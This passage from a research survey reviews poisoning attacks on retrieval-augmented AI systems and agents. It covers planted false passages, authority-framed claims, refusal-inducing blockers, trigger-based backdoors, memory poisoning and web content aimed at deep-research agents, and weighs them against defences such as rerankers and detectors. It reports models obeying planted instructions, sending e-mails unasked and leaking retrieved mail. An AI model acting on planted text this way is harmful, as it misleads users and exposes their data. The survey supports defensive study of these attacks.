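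Retrieval alone gives the attacker little control over the answer, because these passages, like the meaningless text in Zou and colleagues' comparison, make no claim for the generator to repeat. Zhong and colleagues tried adding a message by starting each passage with a fixed sentence about a chemtrail conspiracy and optimising only the rest. On Contriever, the share of questions for which a single passage reached the top 20 results fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. With ten passages, the share for which at least one reached the top 20 fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. Up to 19 of those results could still be legitimate, and a generator is unlikely to mention chemtrails when answering a question about football. The message would do more damage in a search engine, where people read the results themselves.

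### One document instead of five

PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, which takes more effort and is easier to notice than planting one. The five passages also outnumber the genuine evidence by an unrealistic margin. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini check the top five passages retrieved for 50 ordinary questions, and for most questions fewer than three were relevant.

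The CorruptRAG attack uses one passage to discredit the other retrieved passages. The passage begins with a copy of the question. It then names the true answer, describes it as an error found in many outdated texts, and says that newer data supports the attacker's target answer. This exploits the expectation that retrieved text is more current than the model's training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever's parameters or the generator, but must know the true answer, which they can usually learn by asking the system beforehand.

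On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 89% to 97% of the time across four generators, compared with 52% to 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG with one passage. Its success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. Additional unpoisoned passages weaken PoisonedRAG, but this attack's claim that the other texts are out of date applies to any number of them.

The basic version affects only the question it was written for. For example, if a planted passage answers a question about which century this is by claiming that we live in the 19th, a user who asks "Are we living in the 19th century?" would still get the right answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites the claim as about 30 words of plausible background knowledge, so that it can also affect related questions. This version did about as well as the basic one on the original questions.

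*One Shot Dominance* (2025) deals with multi-hop questions, which require the reader to connect several facts. A short false statement is at a disadvantage here, because honest passages may each support part of the true answer. The attack, called AuthChain, builds its document in stages:

1. A language model extracts what the question is asking for, the people or things it names and the relations between them.
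2. It drafts a text that gives the target answer. A second model checks whether the draft covers every item and relation, and a third revises it if not. This took 1.3 rounds on average.
3. Another model adds the backing of a suitable institution and a recent date.

The attacker needs the question and a good language model, but no access to the target system. With one document per question, AuthChain succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, averaged across six generators, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the target string. PoisonedRAG with one passage scored 22 to 37 percentage points lower. Its results on Natural Questions were between 44% and 67%, close to what Zhang and colleagues measured, so at least the baseline seems reliable.

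A separate experiment isolated the effect of the institution and the date. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one, and mixed the altered documents with unaltered ones. When half the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 17.9% of the time. Adding signs of authority to the false documents raised this to 55.5%. When three quarters were correct, the same addition raised the rate from 2.5% to 46.1%. Invented signs of authority can apparently outweigh both the model's knowledge and a majority of the documents.

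After three rounds of related dialogue, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 69% to 27%. The researchers suspect that the dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer. Most experiments on RAG poisoning use a single question with no history, so their results may overstate the risk in long chats. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that single-passage attacks also tend to do worse on the frontier models of 2026.

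### Making the system decline to answer

Planted documents can also make a chatbot refuse to answer, which may be enough for someone who wants to hide bad reviews. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming and the planted text a blocker document. A refusal is harder to recognise as an attack than a false answer, because it contains no claim to fact-check and language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons.

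The attacker in these experiments can add one document, edit it repeatedly, ask the system questions and read the replies. The attacker doesn't know which retriever or generator the system uses, or how many passages it retrieves, but does know the exact wording of the target question. Each blocker starts with a copy of that question, which was enough to get it retrieved more than 97% of the time.

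Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing the rest of the planted document. One was to order the model directly to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer. Another was to have GPT-4 write a text that makes the question seem unanswerable, for instance by describing the details as unclear or undisclosed.

The third is a search that needs only the system's replies, not gradients. It starts with a text of 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the program picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, and asks the system the target question with each version of the document in place. It keeps the version whose reply is closest, by embedding, to a chosen refusal. The finished text contains no instructions.

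The next table shows the share of questions that the system answered before the attack but not after it. The chosen refusal was a statement that the context lacked enough information. The ranges cover six open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

| How the attacker wrote the blocker | Questions jammed (Natural Questions, Contriever) |
|---|---|
| Direct order to refuse | 73–87% |
| Search using the system's replies | 34–67% |
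| Text written by GPT-4 | 20–53% |

Across all datasets, retrievers and types of refusal, the search jammed 28% to 73% of questions. But it is slow, averaging 160 rounds, or roughly 5,000 edits and 5,000 questions, for one blocker. The system would also have to index every edit before the next question, which would not happen with a public website that a crawler visits once a day. An operator might also notice someone asking the same question thousands of times.

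Blockers also transferred poorly. A blocker built against one model jammed another at most 19% of the time, and larger commercial models at most 13%. The researchers then ran the search directly against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using only ten questions, and jammed three, one and three of them, respectively.

Models with better safety scores were, if anything, easier to jam. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models compared, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy on one benchmark and was the most vulnerable to jamming. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but one plausible explanation is that attackers can trigger the refusals a model has been trained to give when an answer might cause harm.

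### Waiting for a word or a topic

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually build one by corrupting a model's training data. Backdoors are easier to build in a RAG system, because the retriever already selects texts based on the question.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, use triggers that people type anyway, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. Repeating the name in the document didn't work, since the retriever never ranked that text in the top k. They instead took n questions without the trigger, made a copy of each with the trigger added, and searched for the passage P that minimises

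(1/n) Σⱼ [ Sim(P, Qⱼ) − Sim(P, Qⱼ + trigger) ]

The first term pushes the passage away from ordinary questions, and the second pulls it towards those questions when they contain the trigger. The passage also contains an instruction for the generator. If the generator tends not to follow the instruction, the attacker adds a string of tokens optimised to overcome its safety training. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters to run the search, and also needs the generator's parameters to optimise the extra string.

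Chaudhari and colleagues tested one planted passage with 25 questions per trigger. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, it raised refusals on questions about Netflix from 12.0% to 93.3%. Gemma-7B already refused 57.3% of questions about Spotify without an attack, so its 66.7% refusal rate under attack was a much smaller increase. Another passage instructed the generator to express hatred of whatever the trigger named. The models did this for 80% to 96% of questions under attack and never without it. However, few users would take such an answer for a fair assessment.

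Other planted instructions had more serious consequences. Llama 3 8B used an e-mail tool without the user asking in 64.0% of tests, and it wrote death threats in 28.0%. The researchers also attacked ChatRTX, the NVIDIA application mentioned earlier, without knowing the design of its retriever. A document with the trigger "Xbox" produced the hostile answer, and another with the trigger "credit" made the application print the e-mails it had retrieved. The researchers gave no success rates for these demonstrations, which they reported to NVIDIA.

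*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the trigger from a word to a topic. To target questions about the Republican Party, for example, the attacker gathers terms such as "Trump" and "red states" from news and encyclopedia articles. An optimiser then writes passages whose embeddings are close to those of questions containing these terms and far from those of other questions. Some terms lead to similar passages, which the attacker can merge so that fewer are needed. The attack requires access to the retriever's parameters but no knowledge of the generator.

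In BadRAG, ten planted passages were enough for a 98.2% retrieval rate on triggered questions. Depending on what the passages contained, they raised GPT-4's refusals from 0.01% to 74.6%, or its negative answers from 0.22% to 72%. The ten passages made up 0.04% of the collection, which implies a total of only about 25,000 passages, far fewer than in the collections Zou and colleagues used. The number of planted passages also seems to matter. BadRAG's refusal attack uses statements that the context is private, and when Shafran and colleagues planted a single document of this type, it had no effect.

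*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that look up past tasks and imitate the solutions. Its trigger is a short optimised phrase rather than a natural word. Adding the phrase to an instruction moves the instruction to a region of the embedding space where the only nearby entries are the attacker's. An ordinary user would never type such a phrase, so the attacker also has to get it into the instruction. But the attack hardly affects instructions without the trigger, on which accuracy fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points.

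The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles health records. With 2 to 20 planted entries, all the retrieved examples were poisoned in an average of 81.2% of cases. When that happened, the agent took the attacker's intended action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The attack success rate of over 80% reported in the abstract matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of harmful outcomes.

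Even 62.6% may be too high. In one health-records setup, the agent took the intended action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet 68.9% of the tests were counted as producing the harmful outcome. That agent answered only 32.8% of requests correctly without an attack. Some of the harmful outcomes were probably ordinary failures, but the results include no baseline to separate these from failures caused by the attack.

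AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an indirect route, in which the agent reads poisoned text from a tool during one task, saves it to memory when the session ends and retrieves it in later sessions.

### Shifting opinions

Questions such as "Should abortion be legal?" have no single correct answer for an attacker to replace. A RAG system normally answers them by summarising documents from several sides, so an attacker can change the summary by changing which documents the system retrieves, even if none of them contains a false statement.

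*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without access to the retriever, by training a substitute for it. The attacker first asks the system to repeat the texts it has retrieved, which ChatGPT with web search did word for word in a March 2025 test. The substitute is then trained on each question, with the retrieved texts as examples of relevance and randomly chosen texts as examples of irrelevance. A white-box search on the substitute finds a few words that raise a document's rank, and the attacker adds these words to documents that already take the desired side.

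In one study, planted documents shifted answers across four subject areas by an average of 50% towards the attacker's side, and shifted the views of people who read those answers by 20%. Few studies of RAG poisoning measure the effect on readers. The attack assumes that the attacker can make unlimited queries and that the system will repeat its sources. An operator could fairly easily stop the system from repeating them, but this would make it harder for users to check the sources.

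*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) targets a whole topic, so the attacker doesn't have to predict each question. On its measure of stance, the attack shifted answers by an average of 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 as the generator and 0.24 with Llama 3.1. PoisonedRAG, which plants a false answer to one question, shifted them by 0.09 and 0.10 respectively, so it appears less effective at influencing opinion on a topic.

Fact-checking offers little protection against either attack, because the answer could be biased by what the retriever left out even if every sentence in it is accurate and properly sourced.

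### False facts and hidden orders

Some of these attacks give the generator a false or one-sided claim, and others give it an instruction, which makes them indirect prompt injection. *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an instruction. According to *One Shot Dominance*, the HIJACKRAG passage consists of the target question, a text from a public collection of prompt attacks that draws the model's attention away from its task, and an instruction to print the target answer.

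How often planted instructions work depends heavily on the generator. *One Shot Dominance* tested attacks that plant a single document, using questions from HotpotQA. HijackRAG, which plants instructions, succeeded 77% of the time with GPT-4 and 22% with Llama 3 70B, while AuthChain, which plants false claims, stayed between 85% and 90% for all six generators. A model can learn to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, but it can't learn to ignore their factual claims, because it needs those to answer.

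Planted instructions and planted false facts also call for different detectors. A detector can look for instructions in the passage itself, because a maintenance manual or a news report rarely addresses the language model reading it. A claim such as "The warranty lasts three years" looks the same whether or not it is true, so a detector has to compare it with something outside the passage, such as other documents, the model's own knowledge or a record of who wrote it.

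Zhang and colleagues, who developed CorruptRAG, tested both kinds of passage with a prompt-injection detector, a language model that judges whether a text is an attack. It caught 95% of passages containing a direct order, which reduced that attack's success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages, a lower rate than the 20% of clean text it wrongly flagged. A warning in the prompt against following other instructions cut the success rate of direct orders from 78% to 63% but left CorruptRAG's at 94%.

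Training a model to separate instructions from data has a similarly uneven effect. Shafran and colleagues tried one such method, StruQ, on 20 questions per model. With Llama 3 8B, the share of questions jammed by a direct order fell from 55% to 15%, while the share jammed by blockers from the search rose from 35% to 40%. Mistral showed the same pattern, but on the older Llama-7B, direct orders worked slightly better after the training. A second method, SecAlign, greatly reduced both kinds of blocker on all three models, so training against injected orders can sometimes help against passages that contain none.

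Optimised gibberish needs a third type of check, perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The blockers from the search averaged 290.64, compared with 15.93 for clean documents, so they are easy to detect. A perplexity filter doesn't help with AuthChain, whose fluent documents had about half the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's. An operator who installs only a prompt-injection filter, or only a perplexity filter, has covered one type of planted document and may wrongly feel safe from the others.

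### Images, knowledge graphs and code

Attackers can plant images, false links in knowledge graphs, and material for programming assistants, as well as prose. Some RAG systems retrieve both images and text, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists three attacks that poison these collections: MM-PoisonRAG, One Pic and *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025). A text filter would miss a false claim that appears only in an image. The survey also lists knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, as possible targets. A false link, such as one between a company and its supposed owner, could affect every question whose answer depends on it, and the attacker wouldn't have to guess how users will phrase those questions. There is much less published evidence on poisoning graphs than on poisoning text. For programming assistants, the survey describes attacks that plant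 examples, documentation or software dependencies. The harm may then come from a developer running the generated code rather than from someone believing a false answer.

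## How well do the attacks work in realistic retrieval systems?

Most of the experiments described so far favoured the attacker. The knowledge bases held few passages that answered the target question, the systems had no reranker, and the planted passages could often fill every place in the context. When researchers changed these conditions, success rates dropped, in some cases to almost nothing. Attacks designed for the new conditions then reversed much of the drop.

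### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on a benchmark called RAG Security Bench. Its lead author also led the work on CorruptRAG, both versions of which are among the 13. The benchmark uses the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. By default, the system ranked passages with Contriever and cosine similarity, retrieved the top five and had GPT-4o-mini write the answer. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the answer matched the attacker's target. The researchers probably planted five passages per question, judging by the retrieval scores.

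They also made two enlarged copies of each dataset, one with five additional correct passages for each target question and the other with 30, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the results for Natural Questions. Each cell shows the poisoned share of the top five passages, followed by the attack success rate.

| Attack | Original | 5 more correct passages | 30 more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
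| Instruction to give the target answer | 91% / 94% | 20% / 16% | 8% / 8% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 96% / 62% | 48% / 11% | 19% / 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS (basic version) | 86% / 89% | 7% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten as background knowledge) | 95% / 88% | 40% / 50% | 17% / 20% |
| Order to refuse | 75% / 85% | 6% / 3% | 2% / 2% |

CorruptRAG-AK remained the most effective attack on all five medium-sized copies and on four of the five large ones. On the large copy of MS-MARCO, it still succeeded 44% of the time. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues name CorruptRAG-AS as the attack that stays effective, but their results show that it is CorruptRAG-AK.

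Two of the trigger-based attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, did poorly with cosine similarity even on the original dataset, succeeding 35% and 0% of the time. With the dot product, their success rates rose to 81% and 97%. These attacks seem to rely on vectors with large magnitudes, so the similarity measure matters much more for them than for PoisonedRAG.

### Why extra correct passages help

One reason is that poisoned passages compete with correct ones for places in the retrieved results. Without an attack, Zhang and colleagues found only one correct passage in the top five for most Natural Questions queries, so PoisonedRAG's passages could fill an average of 4.8 of the five places. With five more correct passages available, they filled 2.4 places, and with 30 more they filled about one.

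Retrieving fewer false passages explains only part of the drop. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, two false passages among five produced a 76% success rate, whereas here an average of 2.4 produced 11%. The generators and scoring rules differ, but the other retrieved passages probably matter more. With the original dataset, most of them don't answer the question, so a false passage may be the only one that does. With the enlarged copies, the generator also receives several passages that agree on the right answer.

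CorruptRAG-AK took slightly fewer places in the context than PoisonedRAG on the medium-sized copy but succeeded more than four times as often. Its passages describe the true answer as outdated, which can lead the generator to discount the correct passages. CorruptRAG-AS also describes the true answer as outdated, but on average only about one of its passages reached the context for every three questions. When the researchers used a version of Contriever further trained on MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded 66% of the time on the medium-sized copy and 33% on the large one, so its poor results under the default settings may not carry over to other retrievers.

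The number of correct passages matters far more here than the size of the knowledge base. The large copy of Natural Questions added only 3,000 texts to about 2.7 million. Retrieving more passages also helps only if some of the additional ones are correct. On the original dataset, most attacks stayed highly effective as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant.

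The enlarged datasets probably overstate how much redundancy would protect an ordinary knowledge base. The researchers put the exact target question in front of every added correct passage, as the attacker does with poisoned passages. Lists of frequently asked questions have this format, but most manuals and news articles don't, so the attacker would keep an advantage in retrieval even if many correct documents covered the subject. The subjects most at risk are probably those that few documents cover, such as a new product or a company rule that appears in a single file.

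### Systems that search differently

Zhang and colleagues also tested more elaborate systems, using passages written for plain RAG. The table shows attack success rates for plain RAG and four of these systems on the original Natural Questions dataset.

| System | How it uses retrieval | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Searches once for every question | 62% | 88% |
| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier decides whether the question needs a search | 55% | 83% |
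| IRCoT | Searches repeatedly until its response contains an answer | 60% | 87% |
| SuRe | Writes several candidate answers and compares the evidence for each | 48% | 63% |
| FLARE | Searches only if the model's own answer has a low probability | 11% | 12% |

Repeated searching did not help IRCoT, probably because a poisoned passage supplies an answer in the first round and the system then stops. FLARE did much better because it often ignores the knowledge base, but this lowers its accuracy when the knowledge base is good. On the large copy of Natural Questions, under the PoisonedRAG attack, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for plain RAG. FLARE is also a poor fit for a company's internal documents, since people consult those for facts the model never learned.

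An agent that can look for corroboration seems to resist poisoning better than IRCoT. *Architecture Matters* compared four designs, all with GPT-5-mini as the generator and one CorruptRAG-AK passage per question. It used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which Contriever placed a correct passage in the top ten. The attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that plain RAG had answered correctly without an attack. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could reword its searches and run any number of them.

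A recursive language model, which writes code to inspect a large body of text and calls itself on parts of it, had the lowest rate, 24.4%. It worked through about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten. Without an attack, these three designs all answered about 92% of questions correctly, so baseline accuracy doesn't explain the differences. But the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of having thousands of unpoisoned passages around the false one.

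A fourth design, in which models are each given one document and debate each other, had a rate of 45.5%. This result is hard to interpret because the design answered only 56.6% of questions correctly without an attack, and the reimplementation differed from the original system.

### Conversations, images and agents

To test longer conversations, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write dialogues that led up to each target question over five turns. The last question used pronouns for things mentioned earlier, and the system rewrote it as a self-contained question before searching. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 44% for PoisonedRAG, from 88% to 48% for CorruptRAG-AK, and from 94% to 17% for a planted instruction.

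The rewriting makes the search differ from the question the attacker copied, and PoisonedRAG's share of the top five results fell from 96% to 65%. The model that wrote the dialogues knew the correct answer, so earlier turns may also have helped the system by including evidence for it. *One Shot Dominance* reported that the AuthChain attack also weakened after related dialogue.

The same test is a poor measure of attacks that aim to make the system refuse. Passages from the AgentPoison attack never reached the top five, yet the systems still declined to answer 29% to 72% of the questions, depending on the model. Those refusals must have had other causes, and the same is probably true of some refusals credited to the jamming attacks.

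A version of CorruptRAG-AK adapted to systems that retrieve pairs of images and text succeeded 83% to 98% of the time across six models, on 50 questions. However, the attacker attached the same image that the user would later submit, which nearly guarantees a match. An attacker could plausibly do this with a widely circulated photo of a famous landmark, but is much less likely to have a picture the user has just taken.

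The agent test also made retrieval easy. The agent looked up past questions and solutions in a memory of 10,000 entries, and the researchers used the target question's embedding as the lookup key for each planted entry. CorruptRAG-AK's success rate ranged from 51% with GPT-4o to 94% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and AgentPoison's ranged from 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% with GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that agents act on poisoned entries once they retrieve them, but weak evidence about how often an outsider could get such an entry retrieved.

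### What a reranker changes

None of the tests above used a reranker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one and found that existing attacks lost much of their effect, even though nobody had trained the reranker to recognise attacks.

Their retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker passed the best five to the generator. They further trained two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on 1,000 ordinary questions, with correct passages as good examples and irrelevant search results as bad ones. The table shows attack success rates on 500 other questions from Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question and Llama 3 8B as the generator. The last two rows show the researchers' own attack.

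| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False text without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, black-box | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, white-box | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

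Copying a question into a passage raises the passage's score with the retriever almost regardless of what else the passage contains. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can relate each word in the question to each word in the passage. Yang and colleagues argue that this lets it detect that the pasted question does not fit the surrounding text and assess whether the rest of the passage answers the question.

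The researchers also appended the target question to every candidate passage before reranking, so containing the question no longer set the planted passages apart. The false text without the question declined least, which is consistent with its having no such advantage to lose.

The experiments don't separate the effects of joint reading, further training and the appended question, so an operator who installs a standard reranker without the last two may not get the same protection. The reranker also raised accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM and to 41.4% with ELECTRA.

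The attacks also rank differently here than in RAG Security Bench, where CorruptRAG-AK was the most robust to extra correct passages. PoisonedRAG was more robust to a reranker. On MS-MARCO with MiniLM, it succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for CorruptRAG-AK. One possible reason is that passages commenting on outdated sources look less like the correct passages the reranker was trained on. Testing only one of these attacks could therefore make a system look safer than it is.

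### Writing for the reranker

The new attack keeps the copied question but changes the false text. A language model writes a paragraph that gives the target answer immediately, sounds like a reference work, adds plausible supporting detail and stays on the question. Rerankers also score honest passages higher for these qualities, so an operator can't simply train a reranker to penalise such writing. This black-box version of the attack needs no access to any part of the system.

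The white-box version uses the reranker's parameters to find small character changes that raise the passage's score. On Natural Questions, it changed about five characters per passage, or 1.3% of the text. The examples contain misspelled words and stray punctuation that a careful reader would notice, although Yang and colleagues describe the altered passages as natural and readable. Passages tuned to one reranker also worked on the other. On HotpotQA, those tuned to MiniLM succeeded 65.8% of the time against ELECTRA, compared with 68.0% for passages tuned to ELECTRA.

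With a single planted passage, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO, both higher than PoisonedRAG's rates with five passages. Giving the reranker more candidates helped somewhat as a defense, at least against the black-box version. That version's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 76.4% with 40 candidates to 63.0% with 100, presumably because the larger set included more good unpoisoned passages.

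The main experiments used generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A supplementary test of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters suggests that size affects how often the attacks succeed. On Natural Questions with MiniLM, the white-box attack succeeded 83.4% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 67.2% against the 14-billion-parameter version. Both models received the same passages, so the larger one was better at resisting them. The study included no frontier models, so it's unclear how far this trend continues.

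### Why success rates from different studies don't match

Studies have measured success rates from about 50% to 97% for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Contriever as the retriever. The lowest rates come from *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested single planted passages on recent models.

| Study | Planted passages / top k | Generator | What counts as success | Success rate |
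|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 / 5 | PaLM 2 | Target answer appears in the text | 97% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 / 5 | Llama 3 8B | Target answer appears in the first sentence | 72.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 / 5 | GPT-4o-mini | A language model judges that the answer matches | 62% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 / 5 | GPT-5.2 | A language model judges that the answer supports only the target | 51% |

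Zhang and colleagues found that much of the gap between their success rate and the original 97% depended on which model wrote the false texts, so this table should not be read as evidence that models have become harder to fool. They had used GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a working text within the allowed number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, success against the same generator rose from 62% to 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini to save money, since a run on Natural Questions cost about $10 with it and $96 with GPT-4.1. Their tests on enlarged datasets therefore used a fairly weak form of PoisonedRAG.

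The scoring rule can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues report a strict success rate, which counts answers that support only the attacker's target answer, and an inclusive rate, which also counts answers that treat both the true and false answers as plausible. For PoisonedRAG against Gemini 3 Flash on Natural Questions, the strict rate was 56% and the inclusive rate was 71%. The gap can be wider in systems that weigh conflicting documents. In one such system running on DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers' own attack had a strict rate of 46% and an inclusive rate of 78% on HotpotQA.

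Studies also differ in which questions they count. *Architecture Matters* tested an ordinary false passage that did not include a copy of the question. In plain RAG, the passage changed the answer to 32.8% of all questions. The rate was 49.3% among questions where the system retrieved the passage and had answered correctly without it. The first figure is closer to an attacker's overall chance of success, while the second measures how easily the passage misleads the generator once retrieved.

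The ratio of planted passages to retrieved passages (k) affects what an experiment measures. *Architecture Matters* argues that if planted passages can fill the whole context, a test shows whether a model follows that context, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. The knowledge base also affects what is measured, because it determines how much honest evidence is available. Comparisons between attacks, models or systems are therefore much more reliable within a single study than across studies.

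### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues offer such a comparison for five generators released between late 2024 and early 2026. Their attack, PURPOSE, presents the false answer as a recent change. For instance, to make a system name the wrong chief executive of Apple, the attacker's passage would report that Tim Cook had stepped down and name a successor. The attacker needs no access to the system and uses a public language model to find out which facts the passage should leave intact.

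They compared it with PoisonedRAG and with PARADOX, an attack designed to learn a retriever's preferences from the sources a system displays. The table shows strict success rates on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question and no special handling of conflicts.

| Generator | PoisonedRAG | PARADOX | PURPOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 71% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51% | 69% | 82% |
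| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 76% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 46% | 60% | 58% |

The newer models resisted PoisonedRAG no better than Llama 3.3, apart from a two-point difference for Qwen3.5-Plus that is too small to mean much with 100 questions. Three of them resisted PURPOSE better. PARADOX succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 96% of HotpotQA questions and against Gemini 3 Flash on 99%. These results are less encouraging than those of Zhurekbay and colleagues, who found single-passage attacks weaker on frontier models.

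Many deployed systems probably combine a reranker with a capable generator, but the studies did not test that combination. Wang and colleagues tested capable generators without a reranker, and Yang and colleagues tested rerankers with small generators. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so there is little evidence on how often a planted passage would get past a well-trained reranker and then change the answer of one of those models.

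## Can deployed AI products be poisoned through the web, shared files or memory?

Yes, deployed products can be poisoned, although the evidence is uneven. Researchers have placed invented facts in the answers of products such as ChatGPT and Grok by publishing ordinary web pages. Others showed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. Businesses already try to influence AI answers to sell things, but there are few measurements of how well this works. The best-known study is a simulation, in which the altered text never reached the public web.

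### Deep-research agents: a simulation

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with cited sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often return the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to many of them. An attacker can therefore plant text where the agent is likely to find it, even without being able to predict the search queries the agent writes.

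The researchers put 176 questions to five agents. Three were open-source systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which used Google results and had GPT-4o-mini write the reports. The other two were commercial products, for which the researchers could see only the citations. The table shows how much of the material came from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and four similar sites.

| Agent | Share of retrieved pages | Share of citations |
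|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Unknown | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages that each open-source agent retrieved. OpenAI's agent cited only three user-generated pages in all its reports, while Gemini cited 623. OpenAI's agent therefore looks much less exposed to poisoning through such pages, though it may read more of them than it cites.

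These shares would be lower for a more ordinary mix of questions, because Zhang and colleagues chose subjects where people value other people's experience and where manipulation could be profitable, such as restaurants, dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract. Reddit accounted for about 7% of Gemini's citations on these questions. The marketing company Profound analysed more than a billion citations from ten AI services in autumn 2025 and found that Reddit's share was 6.3% for Perplexity, 2.3% for Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% for ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025).

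The attacker wants a page that comes up however the user phrases the question. Zhang and colleagues define the recurrence of a page u over a set of related questions Q as

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

where the sum runs over the questions q in Q, and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for q. A page that the agent retrieves for eight of ten questions has a recurrence of 0.8. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each open-source agent retrieved some user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. But those 11 consisted of one question and ten rewordings of it, so the overlap is less surprising than it sounds. It shows that an attacker needn't guess the user's exact words.

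### How often short insertions changed the reports

The researchers wrote software called GEOSTORM that sits between the agent and the search service. When the search results include a chosen page, GEOSTORM adds a false sentence to that result before passing it to the agent. The researchers did not post anything, and the real page stays unchanged. If the search doesn't return the page, GEOSTORM adds nothing.

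In the main test, the agents received only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The researchers added roughly 13 words promoting a fictitious business or product to the snippet of one page per topic. For example, adding one sentence about an invented restaurant to a Reddit result led Co-STORM to recommend the restaurant to a user looking for Mexican food near Austin.

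| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered snippet reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented thing | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, counting only runs where the snippet reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The third row is the first row multiplied by the last (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but those figures match the last row. Across all runs, the attack got its invented name into 22–37% of reports.

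Adding the text to three pages per topic instead of one raised these rates to 33–46%, mainly because at least one page was more likely to turn up.

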